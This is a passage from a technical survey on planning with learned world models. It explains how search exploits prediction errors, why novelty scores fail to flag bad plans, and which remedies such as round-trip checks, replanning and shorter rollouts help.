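Even a few undetected errors can matter a great deal when a planner uses the model's predictions to choose a plan. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier false-alarm example are candidate plans, and the detector misses two of the 20 unfamiliar ones. The model predicts a reward of 12 for each unfamiliar plan, which would really earn 2, and correctly predicts at most 8 for the others. A planner that picks the unflagged plan with the highest predicted reward will choose one of the two that the detector missed. The robot will then carry out a plan that earns 2, even though the detector caught 90% of the unfamiliar plans.

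Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this during a search in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. Their main example uses DINO-WM to steer an agent through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted end is closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. On each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round, starting afresh each time.

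The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. By round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the planner failed on 14 to 68% of the problems it had previously solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

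Scores computed from the predictions hardly distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked. On the door task, AUROC was 0.51 for the predicted distance to the goal, 0.47 for the nearest-neighbour distance to the training data, and at most 0.56 for several other novelty scores. The search had selected plans whose predicted end looked like a real image of the goal, so the predicted ends also looked familiar. Two scores based on the planned actions did a little better, at 0.61 and 0.63.

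A score can still improve the search without identifying individual failures, because it only has to push the ranking in the right direction. Tian and colleagues compared several changes on the door task, all without replanning:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Keep actions within the recorded range | 52% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
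| Penalize actions that don't match the predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the training labels with the simulator | 82% |

The stored positions in the training data moved half as far per action as the agent in the images, and the plans exploited the resulting error. The disagreement penalty recovered about half as much success as correcting these position labels did. Ensemble members that learn from the same faulty labels can share the error, which may be why the penalty did not help more.

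The 76% comes from a method Tian and colleagues call a round-trip check. A small network estimates the total of the five actions between two consecutive predicted states from those states. The check penalizes the plan if its actions add up to a different total. This increases planning time by 0.2 to 3.1%. The check brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success fell in some of those tests.

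A stronger search doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated the reward by similar amounts, and the planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. The paper attributes the overestimation across planners to how the model learns the value of the final state.

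### Shorter rollouts, new measurements and support scores

Shortening a rollout leaves less time for errors to build up. The stopping rules described earlier end a rollout when uncertainty gets too high, and *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies such a rule while the model is still training. But a rule based on single-step uncertainty won't stop a rollout that has drifted into a familiar region, so a fixed upper limit on length is also useful.

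A short rollout may also end before the consequences that matter appear. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot that planned only from its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts. When the five-step planner received a new observation after every action, it succeeded in 30%. The longer rollouts helped more than the new observations, but they took six times as much rollout computation.

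When errors in the predicted state are the problem, the most direct remedy is a new measurement, which corrects both the state and the score. In the example that started at x = 10, the real state at step 10 is 9.04. Restarting the model there raises the single-step uncertainty to 0.18, nine times the threshold, so the flag is strong again. In Berger and colleagues' rollouts, a new image at every step likewise improves the predictions. A filter such as UNISafe also starts each check from a new camera image when the robot runs, but it learns its fallback policy in imagined rollouts, where disagreement may be misleading.

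However, frequent measurements can hide a poor model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) points out that a planner that replans at every step can correct a bad choice before it ruins the episode, so it can succeed often even when its ranking of actions is badly wrong. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found models that earned high rewards even though their rollouts were inaccurate within a few steps. Success with replanning is therefore weak evidence that a model's plan will work when it must run without new measurements.

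The case for support scores is the weakest of the three remedies. If a rollout drifts towards the training data, its distance from those data shrinks along with the disagreement, and a planner can select plans that end in familiar-looking states. Scoring the real starting state and the planned actions avoids part of this problem, because the model's errors can't change either. Adding support to disagreement gave a small gain in some cases and none in others, so engineers should test the combination on their own model before using it.

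An engineer can also use Tian and colleagues' experiment to test the planner. The engineer runs the search on separate problems, carries out the plan after each round in a simulator or on a safe version of the system, and counts the problems that an earlier plan solved but a later plan fails to solve. About 50 problems are enough for a first check. If the count is high, the engineer can stop the search earlier or add a penalty, then repeat the test.
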